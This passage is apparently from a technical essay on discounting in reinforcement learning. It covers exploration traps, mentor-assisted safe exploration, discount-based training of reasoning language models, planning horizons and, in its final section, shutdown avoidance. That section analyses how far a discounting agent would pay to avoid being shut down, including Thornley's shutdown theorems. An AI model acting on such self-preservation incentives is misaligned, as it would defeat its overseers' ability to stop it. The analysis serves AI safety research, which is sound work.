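These numbers are the same at every γ. No row is good in both worlds when judged by regret, but the last two rows are perfect when judged by final shortfall. Plaut and colleagues object to final shortfall because it counts an agent that enters Hell as a success.

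Leike had similarly warned in 2016 that an asymptotically optimal agent has no incentive to avoid traps and even has to explore them all, because any of them might contain hidden treasure.

### Curiosity killed the cat

Cohen, Catt and Hutter, who designed the Inq agent, prove a formal version of this warning in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those with chance events.

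They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value doesn't keep returning arbitrarily close to 1, the highest possible value. The agent can still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, for example on nine steps out of ten. Whether the assumption holds can depend on the discount. For the earlier reward sequence of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, it fails with geometric discounting, because the value at the start of a run of 1s approaches 1 as the runs get longer. It holds with the weights 1/(k(k+1)), because the value converges to 1/2.

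An event, in the theorem, can be anything that a complete history of the agent's life settles. It stays accessible if there are

- a recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring forever,
- a computable way of acting for some fixed number of steps, and
- a fixed positive probability, exceeded every time, that acting this way in such a situation makes the event happen.

If there are no such things, the event has become inaccessible. The theorem is that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in an environment without heaven, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability one.

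The paper's title refers to the destruction of the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem covers every definition. For example, an agent could count as destroyed when all its future rewards are 0, or when its actions no longer affect what it observes. If destruction instead becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated. They concede that this would be an odd word for a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot that can no longer do anything dangerous has lost much of its ability to act.

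The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. For example, if a robot keeps finding itself on a cliff path, one behaviour it must try is walking five steps to the left from there.

1. Suppose the robot completes this walk exactly nine times in its life. There is another computable environment that is identical to the true one until the tenth walk is complete, and pays 1 at every step from then on.
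2. The robot never completes a tenth walk, so it observes the same things and acts the same way in both environments.
3. Whenever the robot is one step short of completing the tenth walk, the best value available in the second environment is 1. The robot's own value stays clearly below 1, because the true environment has no heaven.
4. If it stood at that point infinitely often, its shortfall in the second environment wouldn't go to zero, so it wouldn't be strongly optimal there. It can therefore stand there only finitely often.

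The robot is on the path infinitely often, and each time it is one step short of completing a one-step walk. It must therefore take that step infinitely often. Each time it does, it is one step short of completing a two-step walk, so it must also complete two-step walks infinitely often. The same argument extends to walks of three, four and five steps.

If each walk has at least a 1% chance of ending in a fall, the chance of surviving a thousand walks is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The chance of surviving infinitely many walks is zero, unless something stops the robot from reaching the cliff.

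The argument works for every discount sequence because the proof only compares values one step before the end. It holds even at γ = 0.1, where the robot is so impatient that a paradise five steps away has almost no weight. Impatience makes a robot more willing to enter a known trap, but it doesn't spare the robot from having to test unknown ones.

For a weakly optimal agent the conclusion is slightly weaker. Every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, where "regularly" means that the fraction of time the agent spends in the situation doesn't shrink to zero. Suppose discounting is geometric and a door appears only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A weakly optimal agent, unlike a strongly optimal one, may ignore the door forever, because the occasions on which opening it would matter make up a vanishing share of the agent's time.

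### How much the theorem should worry a finite agent

The theorem does not specify when an agent will fall into a trap. An agent like Inq explores with a probability that goes to zero, so it may survive for an extremely long time before that happens.

Measured from the first step, the eventual disaster may also reduce the agent's value very little. At γ = 0.99, an agent that is destroyed at step 1,000 loses at most 0.00004 of its normalised value, but at γ = 0.9999 it can lose 0.90. Leike gives an extreme example using the Thompson sampling agent, which draws hypotheses at random from its beliefs. If one hypothesis is the average of all the others, the probability the agent assigns to it never changes. If that probability is close enough to one, the agent behaves like a Bayes-optimal agent almost all the time. Judged from the first step by its own beliefs, it then does almost as well as any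 agent can, and it is still asymptotically optimal in mean. Leike sees a conflict between discounting, which gives priority to the present, and a standard that depends only on the distant future.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. These include worlds in which nine falls from a cliff are harmful and the tenth brings eternal reward. One author recalls wondering as a child whether people could fly if they jumped from high enough. The child never tried, and so accepted not finding out. An agent that dismisses such possibilities without testing them avoids the theorem's conclusion, but it gives up the guarantee of learning to act optimally in every computable world.

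### What a Bayesian agent gives up

A Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI escapes the theorem because, as we saw, it may stop exploring for good and so isn't asymptotically optimal.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example without a trap. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 before some step i and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 giving 0 forever and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each step i = 0, 1, 2, …. With γ = 0.9, trying action 1 at step 0 and returning to action 0 if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

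Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step T and gets 0. The probability that the action will ever pay is now 1/(T+3). If we call this probability p, another attempt is worth at most

(1−p)γ/2 + p,

which is more than 1/2 only if p is above (1−γ)/(2−γ). At γ = 0.9 this threshold is 1/11, so a failure at step 9 or later ends the agent's exploration permanently. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 1/101, and a failure at step 99 or later has the same effect. A more patient agent stays curious for longer, but for any γ below one there comes a point where a single failure is enough. If the action starts paying at step 1,000, such an agent will probably never find out, and it then forgoes half of the available reward forever.

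Patience makes no difference at the door. If the agent believes with probability p that the world is good, opening is worth p and staying is worth 1/2 at every γ. It opens the door at once if p is above 1/2 and never if p is below 1/2. Its expected regret is half the smaller of p and 1−p, which doesn't depend on γ either. The Bayesian agent makes the best decision given its beliefs, but its choice depends entirely on its prior, and it has no guarantee in either world. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, given what happens to agents that continue.

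### Assuming that mistakes can be repaired

Most guarantees for learning agents exclude traps by assumption. Some require a communicating environment, some assume the agent is reset to its starting point after each episode, and others evaluate each episode separately, taking any damage from earlier episodes as given. Kosoy points out that algorithms built for the last two settings typically keep exploring at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is harmless in a simulator, but not for a spacecraft or surgical robot that has to learn while operating.

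Leike uses a weaker and more precise assumption, called recoverability. Suppose one agent acts optimally from the start and another follows any policy until step t. An environment is recoverable if the difference between the best values the two can expect from step t onward goes to zero as t goes to infinity, even for the worst such policy. The good world behind the door is recoverable, since an agent that has waited can still open the door and get 1. The bad world isn't, because an agent that has opened the door is stuck at 0, while the optimal agent can still get 1/2.

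With geometric discounting, this assumption is surprisingly strong. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per step, another gives 0, and walking from the second to the first takes ten steps without reward. At γ = 0.99, an agent in the wrong room loses 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096 of its value at every age, so even this harmless environment isn't recoverable. With the weights e^(−√k)/√k, whose horizon grows with age, the loss falls to 0.049 at step 10,000 and 0.005 at step one million. If the horizon grows without bound, any MDP with finitely many states in which the agent can always get back is recoverable.

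Leike then proves a link between asymptotic optimality and regret. Regret here is undiscounted, the total reward over the first m steps that the agent loses relative to the best policy for those m steps. If

- the environment is recoverable,
- the discount weights are positive and decreasing, and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, and
- the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean,

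then its regret divided by m goes to zero as m goes to infinity. Thompson sampling meets the last condition, so under the other two it has sublinear regret. The theorem needs no mentor.

The upper limit on the horizon matters because an agent whose horizon grows in proportion to its age may repeatedly spend a fixed share of its life exploring. Without recoverability, even an agent that knows everything can fail. In this section's first example, an informed agent with γ = 0.8 enters the known trap at the start because entering has a normalised value of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for staying out. It has no shortfall by its own discounted standard, but its undiscounted regret grows by 0.1 at every step.

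### A mentor who does the exploring

If the environment may contain real traps, the agent needs information that it can't safely collect by itself. One source is a mentor who can take over some of its decisions.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. At each step it either takes the action with the highest expected value under its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose. The more it expects to learn, over periods of different lengths, from watching the mentor act and seeing the results, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. The calculation closely follows Inq's, except that Inq plans its own expeditions.

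For a bounded horizon, such as that of geometric discounting, the probability that Mentee defers goes to zero with probability one as time goes to infinity. Also with probability one, its value in the limit is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. An agent that always deferred would trivially match the mentor's value, but it could never do better than the mentor, and the mentor could never stop work. Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn.

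The theorem requires only that the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers possible, so the mentor doesn't have to be an expert. Safety is a separate, informal assumption that the mentor won't do whatever we are worried about.

Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid. Each square had a 0.2 probability of containing a dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and a 0.2 probability of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. With γ = 0.99, Mentee received more reward on average over 20 runs than its mentor and also more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. However, it was slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor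 had led it away.

The grid suits this design because the danger came from exploring, which the mentor took over. Mentee began by giving each square an equal chance of being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Stepping onto an unknown square therefore carried a one in four chance of losing 30 per step forever, so an agent that only maximised expected reward would stay away.

The same agent can behave badly at the door. Suppose its mentor always stays because the door is dangerous, while Mentee's prior gives the good world a probability of 0.6. Mentee learns nothing about what is behind the door from watching the mentor stay, because its beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the environment. When it acts for itself, it opens the door. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that Mentee explores safely but may still destroy itself while trying to earn reward. The theorem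 still holds, because a mentor put in the same trap would also earn 0.

### A mentor who never enters a trap

Kosoy's agent does treat the mentor's behaviour as evidence about danger. Each of its hypotheses describes both an environment and how the mentor acts there, and in each of them the mentor must be "ε-sane". In every state, a sane mentor

- never takes an action that lowers the best value in the limit as γ goes to one, and
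- takes some Blackwell-optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

At the door, this means that the mentor never opens it in the bad world, but in the good world opens it with some minimum probability each time the agent asks. Suppose that probability is 0.1. The chance that the door stays shut through 44 requests in the good world is then 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%. If the agent stops asking after 44 failed requests and stays where it is, its regret in the bad world is zero. In the good world it loses a little from waiting, and a little more from the 1% chance of giving up too soon.

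| γ | Smallest possible worst-case regret without a mentor | Regret in the good world after asking up to 44 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.044 |
| 0.999 | 0.25 | 0.009 |
| 0.9999 | 0.25 | 0.005 |

With 44 questions, the regret can't fall below 0.0048 at any γ. But a more patient agent can justify asking more often, and its regret then goes to zero as γ goes to one, so the mentor makes the pair of worlds learnable.

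Kosoy's general algorithm divides time into intervals whose length grows like (1−γ)^(−1/4). Within each interval, the agent acts on a single hypothesis, drawn as in Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the action must be safe, so the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor to act.

An agent that insisted on certainty might keep asking questions forever, so this one discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cutoff, which shrinks like (1−γ)^(1/4) as γ goes to one. The agent accepts a small risk of discarding the true hypothesis and walking into a trap. Using the cutoff ensures that each question gives it at least a minimum amount of information. Since it starts with a limited number of hypotheses, it then needs only a limited number of questions.

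Normalised regret is at most a constant times (1−γ)^(1/4), and the number of questions grows at most like (1−γ)^(−1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times longer divides the bound on regret by 10 and multiplies the bound on questions by 10. The share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero as the horizon grows.

The mentor needn't be good at the task. In a problem with no traps, a mentor who picks actions at random is sane for a small enough ε, even though always following that mentor would give regret that doesn't shrink as γ approaches one. The agent does better because it needs the mentor only to learn which actions are safe, and works out for itself which of them is best.

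The conditions are strict in other ways. A mentor with even a one in a million chance of entering a trap doesn't count as sane. The discount factor must be above the Blackwell threshold of every hypothesis, which can be extremely close to one even for small MDPs. The constant in the regret bound is also large, and grows as N^(3/2) with the number of hypotheses N. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound falls below 1, the worst possible regret, only when 1/(1−γ) is above roughly 28 million, even if we set an unspecified factor to 1 and assume that reversible mistakes lose little reward. At lower values of γ, the theorem guarantees nothing. The door example suggests that an agent can do much better than the bound in easy cases.

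### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's theorem covers finitely many states, so a long-lived agent could in principle ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues point out that a real agent probably never sees exactly the same state twice. They allow infinitely many states, each described by n numbers, and let the agent apply what it has learned about one state to similar ones.

Their setting has no discounting. The agent runs for T steps, and they study what happens as T goes to infinity. When the agent asks for help, the mentor shows what they would do in the current state. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and then act separately. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent loses reward at every later step, so regret includes all the reward lost to a trap.

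The agent learns to predict the mentor's actions by asking at random moments. In each state, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the predicted action in a similar state, one within some distance δ. If so, it takes that action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and follows the answer.

The argument relies on "local generalisation". If the agent uses advice from a state at distance δ, the probabilities of what happens next differ from those under the right action by at most Lδ, for some constant L. Suppose the agent mispredicts the mentor on R of the T steps. The probability that these mispredictions send it somewhere the mentor wouldn't have gone is then at most about LδR. Such a detour can increase regret by up to 1 per step for the rest of the run, so the resulting regret is at most about T · LδR.

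For regret to grow more slowly than T, the total probability of a detour over the whole run must therefore go to zero. This is possible because the agent chooses its settings to suit T, using a smaller δ, and so stricter checks, for longer runs. With δ = T^(−1/(n+1)), the total probability falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms. Both the regret and the number of questions then grow at most like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so both go to zero per step.

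| Numbers describing a state | Growth of regret and questions | Steps until the rate per step falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10⁸ |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10¹² |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10⁴⁴ |

The last column ignores constants and logarithms. When one number describes each state, average regret shrinks as the run gets longer, at the same rate as Kosoy's bound shrinks as 1/(1−γ) grows. With ten numbers per state, the guarantee is only of theoretical interest, because the agent has to ask questions throughout a ten-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce how much the agent has to ask.

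The mentor may be far from optimal and even enter traps, because the agent only has to match the mentor. But the mentor must act by a fixed rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn, and must be available whenever the agent asks. The agent also has to see the full state and measure distances between states exactly. This amounts to recognising unfamiliar situations without error, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem. They would also like agents to learn caution without a mentor, for example from bad experiences that aren't disastrous, as people do after food poisoning. Their model doesn't cover this.

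| Approach | What it assumes about the mentor | Guarantee | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverability (Leike) | no mentor, but mistakes must become repairable | average regret against the best policy goes to zero | time to infinity |
| Mentee | policy is among those considered, and we trust it to be safe | does at least as well as the mentor from where the agent stands | time to infinity, γ fixed |
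| Delegation (Kosoy) | never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | normalised regret against the best policy goes to zero | γ to one |
| Asking when unsure (Plaut and colleagues) | follows a learnable rule, good or bad | average regret against the mentor goes to zero | length of run to infinity |

The three mentored agents respond differently to a mentor who is too cautious and stays even in the good world. Mentee ignores the caution and opens the door if its own prior favours opening it, which happens to be right here. Kosoy's agent assumes that the mentor is sane and that a sane mentor would open a good door, so it wrongly concludes that the world is bad and stays, losing half of the available reward. The agent of Plaut and colleagues also stays, but has no regret by their measure.

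## Discounting in the training of language models that reason

Suppose a language model writes out its reasoning before answering a maths question, and can follow one of three policies. The first is right 90% of the time and takes 100 steps, the second is right 90% of the time and takes 80, and the third is right 80% of the time and takes 50. A right answer earns a reward of 1 at the end and a wrong one earns 0, so the value of each policy is its success rate times γ to the power of its number of steps.

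| γ | 90% in 100 steps | 90% in 80 steps | 80% in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 0.999 | 0.814 | 0.831 | 0.761 |
| 0.997 | 0.666 | 0.708 | 0.688 |
| 0.99 | 0.329 | 0.403 | 0.484 |

Without discounting, the two accurate policies, which take 80 and 100 steps, tie. At any γ between 0 and 1, the 80-step policy is better than the 100-step one. The 50-step policy is better than the 100-step one when 0.8γ⁵⁰ exceeds 0.9γ¹⁰⁰, or when γ is below about 0.9976. It is better than the 80-step one when γ is below about 0.9961. When γ is between that value and 1, only the 80-step policy is optimal, so it is Blackwell-optimal. If every policy took ten times as many steps, the 0.9961 threshold would rise to 0.9996.

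### Accuracy first, then length

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use this effect to train models to reason more briefly. They treat writing as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and a program checks the final answer.

Let p be a policy's success rate and L the average length of its successful answers. For γ near one, its value is

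p − (1−γ)pL + smaller terms.

This is the earlier expansion in gain, bias and further terms. Every answer ends, so the gain is 0. The bias is the success rate, and length first appears in the next term. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest success rate in its class. They also prove that it has the smallest L among the policies with that success rate.

They also state a converse for deployed models, that all such shortest policies are Blackwell-optimal, but this isn't true in general. Suppose one policy answers two questions correctly in 100 tokens each, and another answers them in 50 and 150. Both average 100 tokens, but at γ = 0.99 the first is worth 0.366 and the second 0.413. Each extra token reduces an answer's value by a little less than the one before, so discounting favours uneven lengths.

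L also excludes wrong answers. These receive a reward of 0 regardless of length, so discounting doesn't discourage a model from writing long answers to questions it can't solve. Ayoub and colleagues call discounting equivalent to a small penalty per token. The two are nearly equivalent for right answers when γ is close to one, but a penalty per token would also apply to wrong answers.

The theorem depends heavily on the class of policies. If the class were unrestricted, the best policy would immediately write the right answer to every question, without any reasoning. The class therefore has to reflect what a particular network can do and its need to work things out in writing.

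Ayoub and colleagues assume a finite class of policies to prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists. This assumption fails during training, when the model samples tokens and gives every one a nonzero probability. If one first token leads to a right answer and another to a wrong one, the model can always do better by moving the probability of the right token closer to one, so no policy is the most accurate. They therefore apply the result to the deployed model, which always takes its most probable token. With a finite vocabulary and a length limit, there are finitely many such policies, though the theorem does not show that training finds the best of them.

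Their bound on the Blackwell threshold adapts Grand-Clément and Petrik's, with each possible text as a state. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 786 tokens allow about 10³⁹³⁰ texts, so the bound doesn't help in choosing γ. A cruder but more useful argument assumes that no answer has more than H reasoning tokens. Discounting then never multiplies a reward by less than γ^H, so the best policy under discounting is at most 1−γ^H less accurate than the most accurate policy.

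### Shorter answers in twelve comparisons

Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They did not discount a second reward, for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on one test fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out tags that the checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

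Discounting can also make a model stop early and lose its ability to reason. To prevent this, the researchers penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. Discounted runs produce fewer tokens, so where this affected the comparison, they adjusted the number of sampled answers to give both methods similar amounts of training data.

They trained four models: Meta's Llama 3 8B, Microsoft's Phi-4, and the 7B and 14B versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They trained and tested the two smaller models on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder problems). They trained the two larger ones on part of a separate collection, DeepScaleR, and tested them on four other benchmarks.

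| Model | Test | Accuracy without → with discounting, % | Mean length, tokens | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 → 91.1 | 218 → 170 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 → 81.1 | 125 → 109 | −13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 → 64.6 | 491 → 385 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 → 24.8 | 328 → 258 | −22% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 → 61.0 | 1,134 → 716 | −37% |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 → 19.3 | 1,264 → 800 | −37% |
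| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5 → 29.9 | 554 → 318 | −43% |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9 → 35.7 | 1,060 → 708 | −33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 → 59.5 | 737 → 582 | −21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 → 10.7 | 891 → 700 | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.2 → 27.4 | 522 → 437 | −16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1 → 34.8 | 798 → 684 | −14% |

Answers became shorter in every comparison, and accuracy fell slightly in three. I put little weight on the large gains in accuracy. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so Phi-4's improvement there amounts to 1.6 questions.

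The way Ayoub and colleagues chose γ also helps explain why accuracy held up. For each model and dataset, they tried several values, kept those that matched the undiscounted model's training accuracy, and reported the one with the shortest answers. So the table shows that a search found a suitable γ in each case. The models all date from 2024, and their answers averaged under 1,300 tokens, so the results may not hold for models that reason at much greater length.

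The discount factors used for the table are not given, but the conference version, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026), charts a separate sweep on GSM8K with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, using 1−γ values of 0.0000001, 0.00000025 and 0.0000005. Lower values of γ reliably shortened the answers but could reduce accuracy.

These discounts are weak. Even the strongest has a half-weight horizon of about 1.4 million tokens, while answers were limited to 1,536. At that discount, cutting 300 tokens from a right answer raises its reward by only 0.00015. By the bound above, an optimal policy would lose less than 0.08 percentage points of accuracy, so any larger loss must come from the training process.

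The training method, GRPO, probably explains why such a weak discount has any effect. It samples several answers to each question and scores each one relative to the others, usually dividing by the spread of their rewards. If all the answers are right and well formatted, they differ only in length, and the division turns tiny differences in reward into large differences in score. A γ chosen for this method is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy its designers would give up for brevity.

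### When the model of the future is wrong

Ayoub and colleagues discount because they want short answers. A designer who cares about the distant future may also choose a low γ, because the agent can't predict that future well.

Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 now, action b gives nothing, and both lead to equally good futures. The agent's model of the world wrongly predicts 0.02 more reward per step after b. At γ = 0.99, this error adds 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 to the agent's estimate of b's value, so the agent picks b. At γ = 0.9, it adds only 0.18, so the agent correctly picks a. The agent therefore does better by planning with 0.9, even if the designer judges the results with a discount factor of 0.99.

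*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) developed this idea for models estimated from data. It credits Petrik and Scherrer with showing in 2009 that a shorter horizon can help when approximations make a model wrong. The paper distinguishes the evaluation discount factor, which defines the goal, from the planning discount factor, which the agent uses to choose a policy.

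Their explanation is that a low planning discount factor limits overfitting, the tendency to mistake noise in the data for a real pattern. With the rewards fixed, the set of policies that could be optimal under some transition probabilities depends on γ. At γ = 0, only immediate rewards matter, so the set contains one policy, barring ties. As γ rises, policies join the set and never leave it. With 10 states and 2 actions, the set contains at least 256 of the 1,024 policies once γ is close enough to one, unless every state offers the same highest reward.

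Every policy that is optimal in some environment at γ = 0.9 is also optimal in some environment at γ = 0.99. To prove this, we can slow the original environment down so that it stays put with probability 10/11 at each step. An agent with γ = 0.99 then faces the same choices as before, with every value multiplied by ten, so the same policy is optimal.

Write γₑ for the evaluation discount factor, and suppose that the agent has seen n samples of each action in each state. For rewards between 0 and 1, Jiang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1−δ the loss in raw value is at most

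(γₑ − γ)/((1−γₑ)(1−γ)) + 2/(1−γ)² · √(ln(2SA|Π|/δ)/(2n)),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and |Π| is the number of policies in the set. The first term is the cost of planning too short-sightedly, and it vanishes at γ = γₑ. The second is the cost of errors in the model. It grows with γ and shrinks with more data, so the best γ in the bound rises towards γₑ as n goes to infinity.

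The bound is too loose to be useful for choosing γ. For 10 states, 2 actions, δ = 0.05 and both discount factors at 0.99, it falls below the worst possible loss only after about 270,000 samples of every action in every state.

The experiments support the general pattern better. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs of this size, with γₑ = 0.99, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short trajectories. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data but on average stayed below about 0.65. Choosing γ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data not used to fit the model, did nearly as well as the best fixed γ for each amount of data.

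They saw the same pattern in a planner that had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of possible futures. An intermediate planning depth always scored highest, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

### Later evidence on the planning discount

Jiang and colleagues left open whether the set of possibly optimal policies grows gradually or jumps at some γ. If it jumps, lowering γ would be a poor way to control overfitting. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the set appears to grow gradually.

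Learning algorithms without an explicit model can also fail at high γ. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), the control algorithm TD3 no longer worked well when γ exceeded 0.99, although the task had a fixed end and needed no discount. *Reward Tweaking* proposes keeping γ low and learning a substitute reward that lets a short-sighted agent still collect a high total. At γ = 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400.

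Lowering γ can hurt performance when the agent must gather information before it acts. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values information with one that plans only for reward. In two tasks that require several observations, both agents behaved identically at γ = 0.9, because neither looked far enough ahead for further observations to be worthwhile. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was 7 percentage points higher in one task and 22 points higher in the other. In a third task, with a single kind of observation, both succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ.

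It is also hard to tell when a model is accurate enough for a longer horizon. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a learned world model and found that the one that best predicted the next step was the worst for long-horizon planning. The experiment can't identify the cause, because it had so few versions and they also differed in how much past input they used. Still, the result is a reason not to use one-step accuracy to decide how far ahead an agent should plan.

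Using a single γ for every state may also be a mistake. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) points out that a few states can make the Blackwell threshold of a whole MDP very high, and suggests using different discount factors in different states.

### Task length is not patience

An AI system's "horizon" sometimes means the length of task it can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by how long the task takes skilled people. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that public models are quickly gaining skills relevant to AI research and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

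The time horizon measures skill. METR (2026) stressed in January that it isn't the time a system can work alone, since AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do. The same method gives time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because the systems see poorly, which has nothing to do with patience. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that the scale is also uneven, because going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

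The discount used to train a language model doesn't measure the model's patience. A maths model trained with γ = 1 gives full weight to a reward at the end of its answer, but its training contains no later rewards, so the lack of a discount gives it no reason to value anything that happens next year. Discounting each token rewards a model for finishing in fewer tokens, even if the task would take a person a week.

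To measure how much a trained system cares about the far future, one would have to offer it choices between smaller benefits sooner and larger ones later, as psychologists do with people, and see where its preference switches. The length of the tasks it can complete does not show this. A system could complete a month-long project and be indifferent to everything afterwards, while another could fail at most ten-minute tasks and still give up a benefit today for a larger one in a century. Proposals to make AI safer through short-horizon training therefore need evidence that the training horizon affects these choices.

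## An agent that would pay to avoid being shut down

An agent expects a reward of 1 at every step from the next one on. If someone shuts it down now, it gets 0 forever instead. The most it would pay now to keep running is the discounted value of the future it would lose:

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ).

This is 9 at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999, and it grows without bound as γ approaches one. For this agent, shutdown is a trap in the sense used earlier.

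The sum covers an unlimited future. If the agent's work would end after 100 more steps anyway, it would give up about 9, 63 and 95 units of reward to avoid shutdown at the same three discount factors, and never more than 100 at any discount factor.

Avoiding shutdown may also take time. Suppose the agent can either earn 1 per step for N steps and then shut down, or earn nothing for N steps to keep itself running and then earn 1 per step forever. The second option is better if γ^N is above 1/2, so the agent will go without reward for any period shorter than its half-weight horizon, which is about 7, 69 or 693 steps for γ = 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999.

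An ordinary project can give the agent the same choice of rewards as a threat of shutdown. The agent's present job gives a reward of 1 per step for N steps and then ends, while the project gives nothing for N steps and then 1 per step forever. If an agent cares only about discounted reward and is patient enough to take on the project, it is therefore also patient enough to spend the same time avoiding shutdown.

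### Three theorems about a shutdown button

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) derives a similar trade-off without assuming geometric discounting. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The first theorem is about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. Thornley proves that an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers to shut down will reliably try to cause it, if six conditions hold:

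- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It predicts what it would choose at the next step and judges its present options accordingly.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to influence the button, only about everything else that happens.
- Shifting probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
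- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.

The agent sees its three actions as gambles on the same two outcomes with different odds, by the third condition, and picks the one that makes its preferred outcome most likely, by the last.

This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that such cases are rare. It assumes completeness, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or finds them exactly equally good. Suppose the agent wants to discover facts and can discover from 0 to 5 in either a short life or a long one. Between lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If 3 facts in a short life are exactly as good as 2 in a long one, then 4 in a short life must be better than 2 in a long one. Each long life can therefore tie with at most one short life, so in at least 30 of the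 36 possible pairs the agent has a preference about how long it runs.

The third theorem adds an assumption about patience. Suppose the agent would give up e units of success at an early step to gain ke units at a later one, and would turn down e extra units at the early step if taking them meant losing le units at the later one. Compare its original life with one that is the same until the later step but ends there.

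If the agent finds continuing to run at least as good as shutting down at that point, it likes continuing with the worthwhile sacrifice even better, so it will give up e units early to avoid the shutdown. If it would rather shut down, it will forgo e extra units early to bring the shutdown about. Every such pair of trades gives a case in which the agent gives up units to influence the button. With geometric discounting and a delay of d steps, the trades are worthwhile when k and l are above 1/γ^d. As γ approaches 1, this bound falls to 1, so the agent will make larger sacrifices for the same later gain.

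In Thornley's example, the agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1. With geometric discounting, this only requires γ to be above 50/101, or about 0.495. The agent will then also give up the 50 facts if it must do so to avoid being shut down before it can discover the 101. Thornley considers this a low standard of patience for a useful agent. A step is only the time between two actions, and an agent that cared about nothing beyond the next step would seem to us to flail wildly.

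### How much impatience would help

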